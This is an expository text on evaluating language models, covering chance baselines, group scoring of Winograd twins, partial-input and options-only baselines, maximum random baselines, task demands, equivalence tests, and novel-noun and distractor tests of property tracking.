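Another way to make guessing less successful is to give credit only when a model answers every item in a matched set correctly. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a 2012 test of commonsense reasoning, contains pairs of sentences that can be scored this way. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" means the trophy. Replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. The two sentences are called twins, and the word that differs is called the special word.

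Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, proposed giving each pair the lower of its two scores, so a model gets a point only if it answers both twins correctly. Independent guessing gives 50% on single sentences and 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% on pairs. Any rule that ignores the special word, such as always choosing the first noun, gives both twins the same answer, so it scores 50% on single sentences but 0% on pairs.

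Twins do not catch every shortcut. A model might associate "large" with trophies and "small" with suitcases, and answer both sentences correctly without working out what fits into what. Candidate switching, which exchanges the two nouns or names, can expose such associations. It works best with names, since a sentence about a suitcase that doesn't fit into a trophy is odd. The following four sentences combine both changes:

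1. Anna thanked Beth because she had given help. (Beth)
2. Anna thanked Beth because she had received help. (Anna)
3. Beth thanked Anna because she had given help. (Anna)
4. Beth thanked Anna because she had received help. (Beth)

| Guessing procedure | Single items | Twins (1+2, 3+4) | Switched pairs (1+3, 2+4) | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| independent guesses | 50% | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| always the second name | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
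| always "Anna" | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "given" means Beth, "received" means Anna | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

All four procedures score the same on single items. The procedure in the last row would look impressive if only twins were tested, because it scores twice as high on them as independent guessing.

If s is the single score and g the group score, the share of pairs in which a model gets exactly one twin right is 2(s − g). Elazar and colleagues tested several models without task-specific training by replacing the pronoun with the correct noun and hiding the special word. Given "because the trophy is too …", for example, a model had to choose between "large" and "small". On WinoGrande, a larger crowd-written test of the same kind, a small model called ALBERT-base scored 52.8% on single sentences and 7.6% on pairs. It therefore got exactly one twin right in about 90% of pairs, which in this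 format means choosing the same word for both. Elazar and colleagues call such results random, but coin flips would get exactly one twin right in only 50% of pairs.

Group scores also help with ordinary multiple-choice questions. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (Gupta, Pantoja et al., 2024) gave credit only when a model answered a question correctly in both the original and a shuffled order. Llama 3 70B Instruct fell from 80.3% to 75.3%, and Gemma 7B from 51.7% to 38.0%. With four options, independent guessing scores 6.25%, as does always choosing A if the shuffling is random. A guesser that picks the same option text in both orders still scores 25%, so the measure lowers the score earned by position habits but not by preferences about content.

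A model's group score can be lower than its per-question score even if it doesn't rely on shortcuts. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 96.3% of questions correctly on RACE, a reading comprehension test, but got every question right in only 86.3% of the groups of four. Unrelated errors at the same rate would give about the same result, 86.0% (0.963⁴).

### What can a model answer from part of the item?

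A test can also contain cues that make guessing easier than these formulas suggest. Elazar and colleagues looked for such cues in the Winograd sentences using two partial-input baselines, which work like the hypothesis-only classifiers described earlier. One deleted both nouns from the sentence and offered them only as answers ("doesn't fit into because it is too large"). The other kept only the part with the pronoun ("because it is too large").

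They applied both to RoBERTa-large, which they had first trained on WinoGrande. Guessing independently would give 50% on single items and 25% on pairs.

| Test | Text the model received | Single items (%) | Pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | full sentence | 89.7 | 79.4 |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | nouns removed | 60.7 | 40.4 |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | part with the pronoun | 64.9 | 33.9 |
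| WinoGrande | full sentence | 71.5 | 58.5 |
| WinoGrande | nouns removed | 53.1 | 31.1 |
| WinoGrande | part with the pronoun | 53.1 | 22.3 |

The original challenge has 136 pairs in this comparison, so the standard error of a 25% group score is about 3.7 points. The 40.4% score is more than four standard errors above chance, and the 33.9% score is more than two above. WinoGrande has 284 pairs and a standard error of 2.6 points, so its 31.1% score is weaker evidence of a cue and its 22.3% score is consistent with guessing.

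The scores above chance mean that models can solve some of the Winograd items without the reasoning they were meant to require. In "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", a model may simply associate "racecar" with "fast", regardless of the rest of the sentence. Models may also have memorized some items. RoBERTa-large solved the trophy sentences under both baselines, and Elazar and colleagues suspect that it had memorized this famous example from the web.

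Models given the full input don't always rely on such cues. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) edited the context of inference problems so that a partial-input model was bound to get them wrong. Models given the full input got most of them right, even though their training data would have let them ignore the context.

A partial-input score at chance doesn't prove that a test is free of cues either, as the example of the crying boy showed. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber also built an extreme case by adding code words to SNLI, a collection of premise–hypothesis pairs with three possible labels. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis:

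| Premise code | Hypothesis code B | Hypothesis code D | Hypothesis code F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears once with each label, so one code word alone doesn't predict the label. The two code words together determine it, so a model could score 100% by memorizing nine combinations without understanding the sentences. A baseline that uses only the premise or only the hypothesis would miss this shortcut.

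The crying boy example comes from the unmodified SNLI dataset, on which a BERT-based classifier scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also received the last noun of the premise. With that noun, the classifier solved (74.6 − 70.1)/(100 − 70.1), or 15%, of the items that had looked "hard" because it got them wrong from the hypothesis alone.

### Multiple choice without the question

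The answer options of a multiple-choice test are a partial input too. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, and tested it on items it had not trained on. The last column applies the chance adjustment from above.

| Benchmark | Uniform chance (%) | Options only (%) | Adjusted score |
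|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 0.19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 0.34 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50 | 83 | 0.66 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 | 0.91 |

MMLU-Pro has ten options instead of MMLU's four, which should make guessing harder, but the additional wrong options, written by GPT-4 Turbo, were easier for the classifier to tell from the right ones. Models prompted with the options alone score lower on GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of the older benchmark HellaSwag, than on HellaSwag. A trained classifier scored higher on GoldenSwag (93% against 87%).

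Recent models can do this without special training. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 67.4% of the RACE questions correctly without seeing the passages. Each question has four options, so guessing would give about 25%. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) found that Gemini 3.6 Flash scored significantly above chance on six video benchmarks without the video.

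Some of this success involves more than a simple cue. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gave 12 language models only the answer options from three benchmarks. All of them beat chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a school science test. The written reasoning showed some shallow rules, such as picking the "messiest" number, but the models also recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements and tried to reconstruct the question. When a model guessed the missing question on ARC and then chose the right answer, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly. This evidence depends on the written reasoning reflecting how the model chose. The researchers checked this in several ways but could not establish it.

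The BenchMarker toolkit from Balepur and colleagues distinguishes shortcuts from correct inferences about the missing question. It flags an item only if models can answer it from the options alone but guess the question incorrectly. For example, if the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine, a model might use a shortcut and choose the can because it is the only drink. It might instead infer that the question is about recycling and answer that correctly.

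Removing the questions that one model can answer from the options alone can leave many that other models can still answer that way. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options for 11,990 exam questions, in eight random orders each. It chose correctly all eight times on 1,419 questions, while uniform guessing would do so on about 0.2. After Ovcharov removed every question that Haiku 4.5 got right at least five times, it scored 20.4% on the rest, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on them and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%. The prediction-marginal baselines for those two models were about 25%, so a preference for certain answer positions can't explain their scores. Ovcharov also found no evidence that the models had memorized the exam.

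The format of the options seems to matter more. On LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, GPT-5.6 scored 22.8% without the question. The options are phrases like "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question and mean nothing without it. Similarly, in tests of entities and categories, the options alone reveal little if both are equally plausible until the model reads which noun has which property.

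### The best of many prompts

Researchers often try several prompts on the same items and report the best result. Even if every prompt produces only guesses, the best one will usually score above 50%. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) therefore compares the best of t prompts with the best of t random guessers.

Let X be the number of correct answers from one guesser on n items, with probability p of getting each item right. The probability of at most k correct answers is the sum of the binomial probabilities up to k:

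F(k) = P(X ≤ k) = Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The best of t guessers has at most k correct answers only if all t of them do. Since they guess independently, that probability is F(k)ᵗ. The probability that the best guesser has exactly k correct answers is the probability of at most k minus the probability of at most k − 1:

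P(best = k) = F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ

Averaging k over these probabilities and dividing by n gives the maximum random baseline:

expected best accuracy = (1/n) Σ k [F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ]

With one prompt, the expected best score from guessing is the usual baseline p. With ten prompts and 100 two-option items, it is 57.5%. This roughly matches a normal approximation, in which the standard error for 100 items is 5 points and the best of ten independent draws averages about 1.5 standard errors above the mean. With 1,000 items, it would take more than 10,000 prompts to raise the baseline to 57.5%.

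A random guesser has a 2.8% chance of getting at least 60 out of 100 items right. The chance that at least one of ten random guessers does so is 1 − 0.972¹⁰, or about 25%. So a score of 60 that looks significant for a single prompt is unremarkable if it is the best score from ten prompts.

Yauney and Mimno tested six models of about seven billion parameters on 16 tasks, with one, two or four worked examples in the prompt. For each of the 288 combinations, they tried up to 200 choices of examples and kept the best score. That score beat the standard baseline in 255 cases, but in 56 of these (22%) it did not beat the stricter maximum random baseline. Five tasks accounted for 51 of the 56.

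The effect was smaller in published results from other researchers. The new baseline overturned 3.3% and 6.0% of the above-chance results in two sets of experiments with ten prompts each, and 9.8% in a set with 320 prompts and 1,000 items per task. Readers often can't calculate this baseline themselves. Of 20 papers that Yauney and Mimno sampled from a 2023 conference, three stated that they reported the best score from several prompts, and only one of those gave the number of evaluations.

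The baseline assumes independent guessers, but different prompts to one model often produce similar answers. Ten similar prompts offer fewer chances of a lucky score than ten independent guessers, so the baseline can be too high. Related items have the opposite effect because they increase the standard error. The best of ten guessers should score about 55% on 200 independent items. If those items come from ten templates, with a correlation of 0.3 between items from the same template, that rises to about 64%.

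Testing the chosen prompt once on new items makes the correction unnecessary, because the standard baseline applies again. Yauney and Mimno checked how well each baseline predicts whether the chosen prompt will beat chance on new items. The standard baseline was right slightly more often than the maximum random baseline (82% against 79%), mainly because most prompts did beat chance and it nearly always predicted that they would. The maximum random baseline made fewer false predictions that a prompt would beat chance.

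## What does a score at or below chance show?

Even with the right baseline, a score close to it is hard to interpret. The model may lack the ability in question, but on a two-option test several other causes also lead to about 50%:

| Cause | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | near 50% on every group of items and in every format | rule out the other four causes |
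| Opposite biases cancel | far above 50% on some items, far below on others | split the score by correct answer |
| The format gets in the way | near 50% in one format, well above in another | try a simpler format |
| There are too few items | a wide margin of error around 50% | run an equivalence test |
| Nobody could answer the items | near 50% for every model | work out what an ideal learner would answer |

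### Biases that cancel

Suppose a test has 100 grammatical and 100 ungrammatical sentences, and a model calls 90% of the sentences in each group grammatical. It classifies 90% of the first group correctly but only 10% of the second, so its average accuracy is 50%. BERT's near-chance average on HANS similarly combined high accuracy on one group of examples with low accuracy on the other.

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, found a real case. They asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct in English, and repeated every question ten times. Half of the sentences were grammatical, so the last two columns below can be calculated from the first two. For example, accuracy on the grammatical sentences is the overall accuracy plus the share of "yes" answers, minus 50 percentage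 points.

| Model | "Yes" answers (%) | Overall accuracy (%) | Grammatical sentences (%) | Ungrammatical sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 60.0 | 59.0 | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 89.1 | 55.6 | 94.7 | 16.5 |
| ChatGPT | 75.0 | 57.0 | 82.0 | 32.0 |

The three models have similar overall accuracy, although text-davinci-003 accepted nearly everything and text-davinci-002 did not. Even text-davinci-003 was slightly sensitive to grammar. It answered "yes" to 94.7% of the grammatical sentences and 83.5% of the ungrammatical ones, a difference that would not appear if it answered "yes" regardless of grammar.

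### Scores below chance

A model that always picks the foil must distinguish it from the target just as well as one that always picks the target. So a score reliably below 50%, like those on Cacioli's noun-only items, points to a preference for the foil, unless the answer key is reversed. A reversed key would turn a score of 80% into 20%. On 80 independent items, about 95% of random guessers score between 39% and 61%, so 20% is much too low to be bad luck.

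However, the score doesn't show which preference is responsible. Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, sentence openings such as "The actors that the boy behind the daughters" and compared the probabilities of a singular verb ("interrupts") and a plural one ("interrupt"). The verb should be singular because its subject is "the boy". On sentences of this form, Chinchilla favored the right verb only 8.2% of the time. It might have favored "interrupt" because it matched the verb to the nearest noun ("daughters"), matched it to the first noun ("actors"), or preferred plural verbs in general.

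The sentences with other combinations of singular and plural nouns help separate these habits. The table shows how often Chinchilla chose the plural verb. The verb should agree with the inner noun ("boy" in the example), so an ideal model would score 0% in the third column and 100% in the fourth.

| First noun | Nearest noun | Plural verb, inner noun singular (%) | Plural verb, inner noun plural (%) |
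|---|---|---|---|
| singular | singular | 25.3 | 85.1 |
| singular | plural | 72.0 | 100 |
| plural | singular | 40.8 | 91.4 |
| plural | plural | 91.8 | 100 |

All three habits seem to contribute. When the inner noun is singular, a plural nearest noun raises the share of plural verbs chosen by about 50 percentage points, and a plural first noun raises it by 16 to 20. Chinchilla also chose a plural verb for 25.3% of the sentences in which every noun was singular, but never a singular verb when every noun was plural, which suggests a general preference for plural verbs. The inner noun also matters, since making it plural raises the share of plural verbs by 60 points in the first row. Someone who tested only the hardest sentences would see a score of 8.2% and might conclude that Chinchilla ignores the inner noun.

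Lampinen suggests that a constant preference could cause errors mostly on difficult items. Suppose the grammar of a sentence adds some support for the singular verb, which is correct, and a fixed preference for plural verbs subtracts 2. If the grammar adds 4 on easy items and 1 on hard ones, the singular verb wins by 2 on the easy items and loses by 1 on the hard ones. The model gets every easy item right and every hard item wrong, so good results on easy items don't rule out a constant preference.

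### Task demands

Psychologists use the term "task demands" for difficulties in a test that are unrelated to the ability it targets. A toddler may fail a test of word knowledge because the instructions are confusing, and a language model may have a similar problem. To answer the question Dentella and colleagues asked, a model needs to know what "grammatically correct" means as well as which sentences are correct.

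Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, tested the same material without this demand. They paired each sentence with a version that differed only in the relevant grammatical feature, and checked which version the model assigned a higher probability. Accuracy was at or near 100% for all the constructions except center embedding, in which one clause sits inside another. People also did badly on those sentences, with 47.1% accuracy. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review of such studies, concludes that the original negative results need strong qualification.

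A habit of answering "yes" can't affect the paired format, but a model can assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in every pair and still be unable to judge a sentence on its own. So Hu and colleagues also repeated the original question with the exact instructions that the human participants had received, including which of two letters to answer with. The "yes" bias disappeared in every model they tested except text-davinci-002. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 then scored higher than people by the original answer key, but text-davinci-003 still scored near chance, so its bias was not the only cause of its low score. Parts of the answer key were debatable. For example, it counted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of the participants accepted them.

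Task demands seem to lower smaller models' scores more than larger models'. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) compared easier and harder ways of testing the same ability in 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For two kinds of reasoning, the easier test was a forced choice and the harder one was free generation. For word prediction and grammar, the easier test measured the model's probabilities and the harder one used its answers to explicit questions. The easier test generally gave better results, and the gap shrank as models grew. The effect of size on the gap was statistically significant in three of the four areas, but not for reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer.

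In the grammar test, the Pythia and OLMo models scored about 50% when asked which of two sentences was more correct, "1" or "2", but did better when the researchers compared the sentences' probabilities. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always answered "1" would score exactly 50% however much grammar it had learned. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B at ten points during training and found that its abilities showed up earlier with the less demanding methods. A chance score from a small or briefly trained model is therefore weaker evidence of a missing ability than the same score from a large one.

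A low-demand format isn't necessarily the fairest one. Scores on a forced-choice test depend on the foils, which are the wrong answers offered alongside the right one. Hu and Frank cite research in which models did better at generating answers than at choosing between them, and they suggest that deliberately difficult foils might explain this.

Examples in the prompt can also reduce task demands. In earlier tests on the kind of sentence Lampinen studied, people had completed 40 practice trials and received feedback after every answer, while the language models had no instructions or examples. Lampinen added two ordinary sentences to the prompt: "The computer that the children build is fancy" and "The chairs that the professor buys are uncomfortable". With two-sentence prompts like this one, Chinchilla's accuracy on the hardest sentences rose from 8.2% to 80.8%, and with eight examples it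 reached 84.2%. Chinchilla did better than the human participants on these sentences, although none of the examples had the hardest structure or used the test vocabulary. Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data and found that people were not clearly above chance the first time they met the hardest structures after practice.

The main objection to giving a model examples is that they can teach it a shortcut. Misra and colleagues gave models examples in which the first noun always had the property in question. Several models then chose the first noun when asked which of two nouns had a property. They scored well when the first noun was right and badly when it was not, so their average stayed near 50%. In a milder case from Lampinen's own results, one randomly assembled prompt included too many sentences with a singular first noun and a plural inner noun, and Chinchilla then made noticeably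 more errors on sentences whose inner noun was singular. Testers can balance the examples so that no position or word form is always right, but they still need conflict items to find out whether the model has picked up some other cue.

### Is a score of 51% the same as chance?

Cacioli's main test for the overhypothesis that members of a category share a shape had 200 two-option items about eight novel nouns. Models trained on the scrambled corpus, which lacks this regularity, served as a comparison:

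| Training corpus | 3.4M parameters (%) | 10M parameters (%) | 25.6M parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| regular | 51.8 | 51.6 | 51.0 |
| scrambled | 53.0 | 53.8 | 50.4 |

None of the differences from 50% was statistically significant. But that isn't evidence that the true score is 50%, because a test with few items could also miss a real difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends that researchers who want to show the absence of an effect first decide how large an effect would matter, then run two one-sided tests. For a margin of 10 points around chance, one test checks whether the data rule out a true score of 40% or less, and the other whether they rule out 60% or more. If the data rule out both, the score is equivalent to chance within that margin. Researchers can get the same answer by checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 40% and 60%.

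By this standard, Cacioli's models were within 10 points of chance in 22 of the 24 combinations of corpus and model size, including all three sizes trained on the regular corpus. With a margin of 5 points, the result for the largest model trained on the regular corpus was inconclusive (p = 0.063). Pooling the three sizes gives a 90% interval of 49.7% to 53.3%, which is within 5 points of chance. However, the three sizes were trained on the same five versions of the corpus, so their results aren't fully independent. Cacioli also added the equivalence tests after seeing the results.

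Narrow margins require many items. Applied to a two-option test with a true score of 50%, Lakens's approximation for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence becomes

n ≈ 0.25 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / Δ² ≈ 2.14 / Δ²

where Δ is the margin as a fraction. A margin of 10 points needs about 214 independent items, 5 points about 860, and 2 points about 5,350. Cacioli had 1,000 answers for each model size (200 items in five training runs), which should have been enough for 5 points. But the reported 95% interval for the largest regular model, from 45.2% to 56.8%, implies a standard error of about 3 points, almost twice the 1.6 points expected from 1,000 independent answers.

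A likely reason is that the models could hardly distinguish the novel nouns. Cacioli compared the activations that different nouns produced in the network's sixth layer, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.728 between trained nouns and about 0.999 between novel ones. When Cacioli replaced the novel nouns' embeddings (the vectors that a model looks up for each word) with those of trained nouns, the similarity fell to 0.735, so the untrained embeddings had made the activations nearly identical.

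If a model barely distinguishes between the novel nouns, it ranks the ten shape words in nearly the same order each time. Its score then depends largely on where the eight nouns' assigned shapes happen to fall in that order. The 200 items therefore provide much less information than 200 independent items would, as is also true of items built from a few templates.

### Could anyone have passed the novel-noun test?

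The equivalence tests establish that the scores were close to 50%, but this matters only if a model with the overhypothesis would have scored higher. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) explains overhypotheses with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that each contains only black marbles or only white ones. Before drawing from a new bag, the person can expect its marbles to be all one color but doesn't know which. If the first marble is black, the person can reasonably conclude that the rest are black too.

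The Bayesian model that Cacioli used for comparison has the same property. It predicts that the next member of a category will have feature k with probability

P(k) = (nₖ + αβₖ) / (n + α)

Here n is the number of members seen so far, nₖ is how many of them had feature k, and βₖ is how common the feature is across all categories. As before, a small α means that members of a category nearly always match. With ten equally common shapes, every βₖ is 0.1. Before the learner has seen any member of the category, n and nₖ are zero, so the formula reduces to αβₖ/α, or 0.1, whatever the value of α. Cacioli's estimates of α for the two corpora give these predictions:

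| Corpus | Each shape, before any example | Same shape, after one example | Each other shape, after one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| regular (α = 0.005) | 10% | 99.6% | 0.05% |
| scrambled (α = 0.78) | 10% | 61% | 4.4% |

The test items, as Cacioli describes them, fit the first column. Each gives the model a novel noun with no example of its category and has it choose between two shape words. The answer key assigns a shape to the noun, but neither the training text nor the prompt connects the two. An ideal learner would consider both shapes equally likely and score 50%. If the items match this description, any learner would score as the models did, whether or not it had the overhypothesis.

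This undermines several of Cacioli's supporting arguments. The preregistered criterion for success was a score at least 15 points above chance and 10 points above the scrambled models, which even an ideal learner could not expect to reach. Neither larger models nor more training text improved the scores, but scores on unanswerable items would stay flat anyway, so this result doesn't support Cacioli's conclusion that model size and the amount of data were not the problem. The Bayesian model's success in estimating α from the training data doesn't support the argument either, since that model would also score 50% on these items.

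Cacioli also preregistered the prediction that accuracy with unfamiliar sentence frames would be at least 75% of accuracy with familiar ones. This came true, but only because both accuracies were close to 50%, which made their ratio close to 100%. Cacioli acknowledges that the result is uninformative. Subtracting chance from both scores first would have shown that there was almost nothing to compare.

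### Showing an example first

Cacioli also ran a more informative test, which put the sentence "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing" before the question. This raised the correct shape word's average rank in the model's predictions from 5.65 to 4.28, where 1 is the top. However, when the question was about a different novel noun, the average rank after the same example was almost as good, at 4.33. Cacioli concludes that the example made the model more likely to use the sentence pattern but didn't teach it anything about zulls. Another possible explanation is that the model was simply repeating words from the previous sentence.

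This test also has a problem, because the novel nouns still had untrained embeddings. A second sentence about a zull was therefore almost the same input to the model as one about another new noun. A model that had learned that categories share a shape, but couldn't distinguish the two nouns, would also have given similar answers in both conditions. The result shows that the models didn't use the example in a way specific to the noun, but not whether they failed to learn the general rule or failed to recognize when it applied.

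*Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (Feinman and Lake, 2018) describes a test that avoids both problems. Neural networks first learned to name objects whose names depended only on shape. The test then presented an object with a new shape, color and texture, followed by three candidates, one matching its shape, one its color and one its texture. The network's choice was the candidate whose activations in the last hidden layer were most similar to those for the first object. A network can pass by treating shape as the important feature, even though it has never seen that shape.

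They also measured the baseline instead of assuming it was one in three. Untrained versions of their simplest network chose the shape match 35% of the time. Untrained image-processing networks chose shape 38% of the time, color 42% and texture 20%, so a network of this kind that chose color 40% of the time would not have learned a preference for color. After training on only three examples of each of four categories, the simplest network chose the shape match 80% of the time. The image-processing network needed more data and reached 75% with six examples of each of eight categories.

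Kemp and colleagues describe a similar test in which children also saw an example before choosing. The children, who were 17 months old, first played for several weeks with objects whose names depended on shape. When they then saw an unfamiliar object and had to find another of the same kind, they chose the shape match 70% of the time in one experiment and 65% in a second.

Feinman and Lake's networks had advantages that Cacioli's models lacked. The simplest network received shape, color and texture through separate groups of input units, and its training directly rewarded it for naming objects by shape. The results show that a test of this kind can detect a learned preference for shape, but given these advantages, they don't show that the transformers should have passed.

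A similar test for text models would need novel nouns with trained embeddings. One way to provide them is to include the nouns in training sentences that don't mention shape, color or texture. After an example such as the zull sentence, the tester could measure how much more probable the example's shape word and texture word become in a second sentence, both for the same noun and for another new one. A forced choice between two shapes would be too crude even here, because the Bayesian learner prefers the matching shape in both rows of the table above. Different rules predict different changes in probability:

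| What the model has learned | Same noun, shape word | Same noun, texture word | Other noun, shape word | Other noun, texture word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat recent words | rises | rises | rises | rises |
| link any feature to its noun | rises | rises | little change | little change |
| categories share a shape | rises | little change | little change | little change |

A further check would be to train a second set of models on a corpus in which texture defines every category. In these models, texture words should rise instead of shape words. Feinman and Lake made a comparable change when they named objects by color, and their networks developed a color bias.

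## Does a model track which entity has which property or action?

"The robin can fly but the penguin can't" and "The penguin can fly but the robin can't" contain the same words. To answer questions about either sentence, a model can keep track of which property goes with which bird. It can also use a shortcut, such as picking the last noun or the most familiar answer. Tests with two or more competing nouns can distinguish tracking from shortcuts.

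### Robins, wugs and daxes

*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) contains three versions of the same comparison. The second and third each block a shortcut that would work on the version before.

| Version | Right and wrong sentences | Shortcut it blocks | Shortcut that still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| base | A robin can fly. / A penguin can fly. | broad differences, such as animals against furniture | a memorized phrase ("robin can fly") |
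| novel noun | A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly. / A wug is a penguin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | the memorized phrase | an association between "robin" and "fly" |
| distractor | A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin. Therefore, a wug can fly. / (same start) Therefore, a dax can fly. | the association | the position of the noun |

A model is scored as correct if it gives "can fly" a higher probability in the correct sentence than in the incorrect one. The flat-tail items described earlier belong to the distractor version, in which the model has to use the link between "wug" and "robin".

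The base version prevents a model from relying on broad differences between nouns only if the foil is similar to the right noun. For the property "has stripes", the foils for "zebra" were "horse", "deer", "giraffe" and the randomly chosen "bat". The 22 models date from 2018 to 2021 and range from small relatives of BERT to GPT-J, which has six billion parameters. The weakest model scored 71% with random foils, while the best scored only 76% with similar ones.

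The other two versions use only animals. Chance is 50% throughout:

| Version | Average accuracy of 22 models (%) |
|---|---|
| base (animals only) | 67.1 |
| novel noun | 68.9 |
| distractor before the relevant sentence | 59.2 |
| distractor between the relevant sentence and the conclusion | 47.2 |

A model that always assigns the property to the most recent noun would score 100% when the distractor comes before the relevant sentence and 0% when it comes after. Any rule based only on position averages 50% over the two orders, and these models averaged 53.2%.

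That average combines different results for two types of model. BERT and its relatives, which use the text on both sides of a word, lost accuracy wherever the distractor was. Models that process text from left to right, such as GPT-2 and GPT-J, did much worse with the distractor in between, and the larger ones did worst. GPT-J chose the more recent noun so often that it scored 26.2 points below chance, even though this score covers only items whose base version it answered correctly. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 also scored below chance on a small sample of these items.

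Models also gave right answers without the knowledge they seemed to need. On pairs where a model got the base version wrong, for example by preferring "A penguin can fly", it was still right 41.3% of the time in the novel-noun version. With a distractor, it was right 55.6% of the time when the distractor came before and 42.8% when it came in between. Misra and colleagues take this as a sign of heuristics, but guessing would produce 50%, and a model that consistently applied its mistaken belief would score 0%.

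It is more informative to compare these figures with accuracy on the pairs whose base version the models got right. That accuracy follows approximately from the averages, since

overall accuracy ≈ 0.671 × (accuracy if base right) + 0.329 × (accuracy if base wrong)

| Version | Base right (%) | Base wrong (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| novel noun | about 82 | 41.3 | 41 |
| distractor before | about 61 | 55.6 | 5 |
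| distractor in between | about 49 | 42.8 | 7 |

What a model has learned about robins and penguins strongly affects its answer in the novel-noun version, but hardly affects it once a second noun appears. *Augustinian BabyLM* reports a similar pattern in small models from 2026, some of which started training with word vectors derived from pictures. These vectors improved accuracy by 1.4 points on the base version and 3.7 points on the novel-noun version, but did not help with distractors.

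A model could pass even the distractor version without using the meaning of "is a", by linking each invented noun to whichever bird shares its sentence. Such a model would also infer from "A wug is afraid of a robin" that a wug can fly. *DERELAB* (2026) makes this kind of rule less useful by adding exceptions. In its invented hierarchies, a group can lack a property that its parent category has, and a more specific group within it can have the property again. The model then has to combine several statements to find the answer.

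### Swapping the order of the nouns

In their 2024 follow-up, Misra and colleagues tested 12 models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, on the distractor items. They put up to six worked examples in the prompt. The property always belonged to the first noun in one set of examples, mentioned earlier, and to the second noun in another. Each set fitted both a position rule and the inheritance rule (if a wug is a beaver, it has a beaver's properties).

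They then tested each model on items in both orders. The table shows the accuracy that each rule predicts, in percent:

| Rule | Examples: first noun right. Test: first | Examples: first noun right. Test: second | Examples: second noun right. Test: first | Examples: second noun right. Test: second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inheritance | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| copy the position from the examples | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
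| always the first noun | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Let a be the accuracy when the position from the examples gives the right answer, and c the accuracy when it gives the wrong one. Suppose the model follows inheritance on a fraction n of the items, copies the position on a fraction h, and guesses on the rest. Then

a = n + h + (1 − n − h)/2

c = n + (1 − n − h)/2

and therefore

h = a − c, n = a + c − 1

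The difference between the model's scores on the two test sets, h, measures how much the model copies the position. The sum of the scores minus 1, n, measures how much it uses inheritance. If the scores are 90% and 60%, h is 0.3 and n is 0.5. If they are 90% and 10%, h is 0.8 and n is 0.

Averaging the gap over both sets of examples can hide a fixed habit. A model that always picks the first noun has a positive gap with one set and an equally large negative gap with the other, so the two cancel out and only the separate results show the habit. The instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B (trained further to follow instructions) had a bias of this kind. It did better on items whose first noun was right, even after examples in which the second noun was always right.

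With no examples, models without instruction tuning scored near chance. Given examples, many improved until they did about as well as on the base version, with little sign of copying the position. The reliance on position described earlier appeared mainly when the researchers turned the same material into a question ("Which one of them has a flat tail?"). In about 11 of 16 comparisons, models relied more on position in the question version, as predicted, and in nine of these that reliance badly hurt accuracy. GPT-2 XL, OPT-6.7B, Llama 2 7B and OLMo-7B showed the clearest gaps. The four instruction-tuned models stayed above chance on both versions.

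Misra and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model has to produce. In the original version, the text already contains the noun, and the score depends on the probability of "has a flat tail". A habit of choosing the first noun is little help in predicting that phrase. In the question version, the answer is one of the two nouns, so the model can choose the noun in the same position as the answers in the examples.

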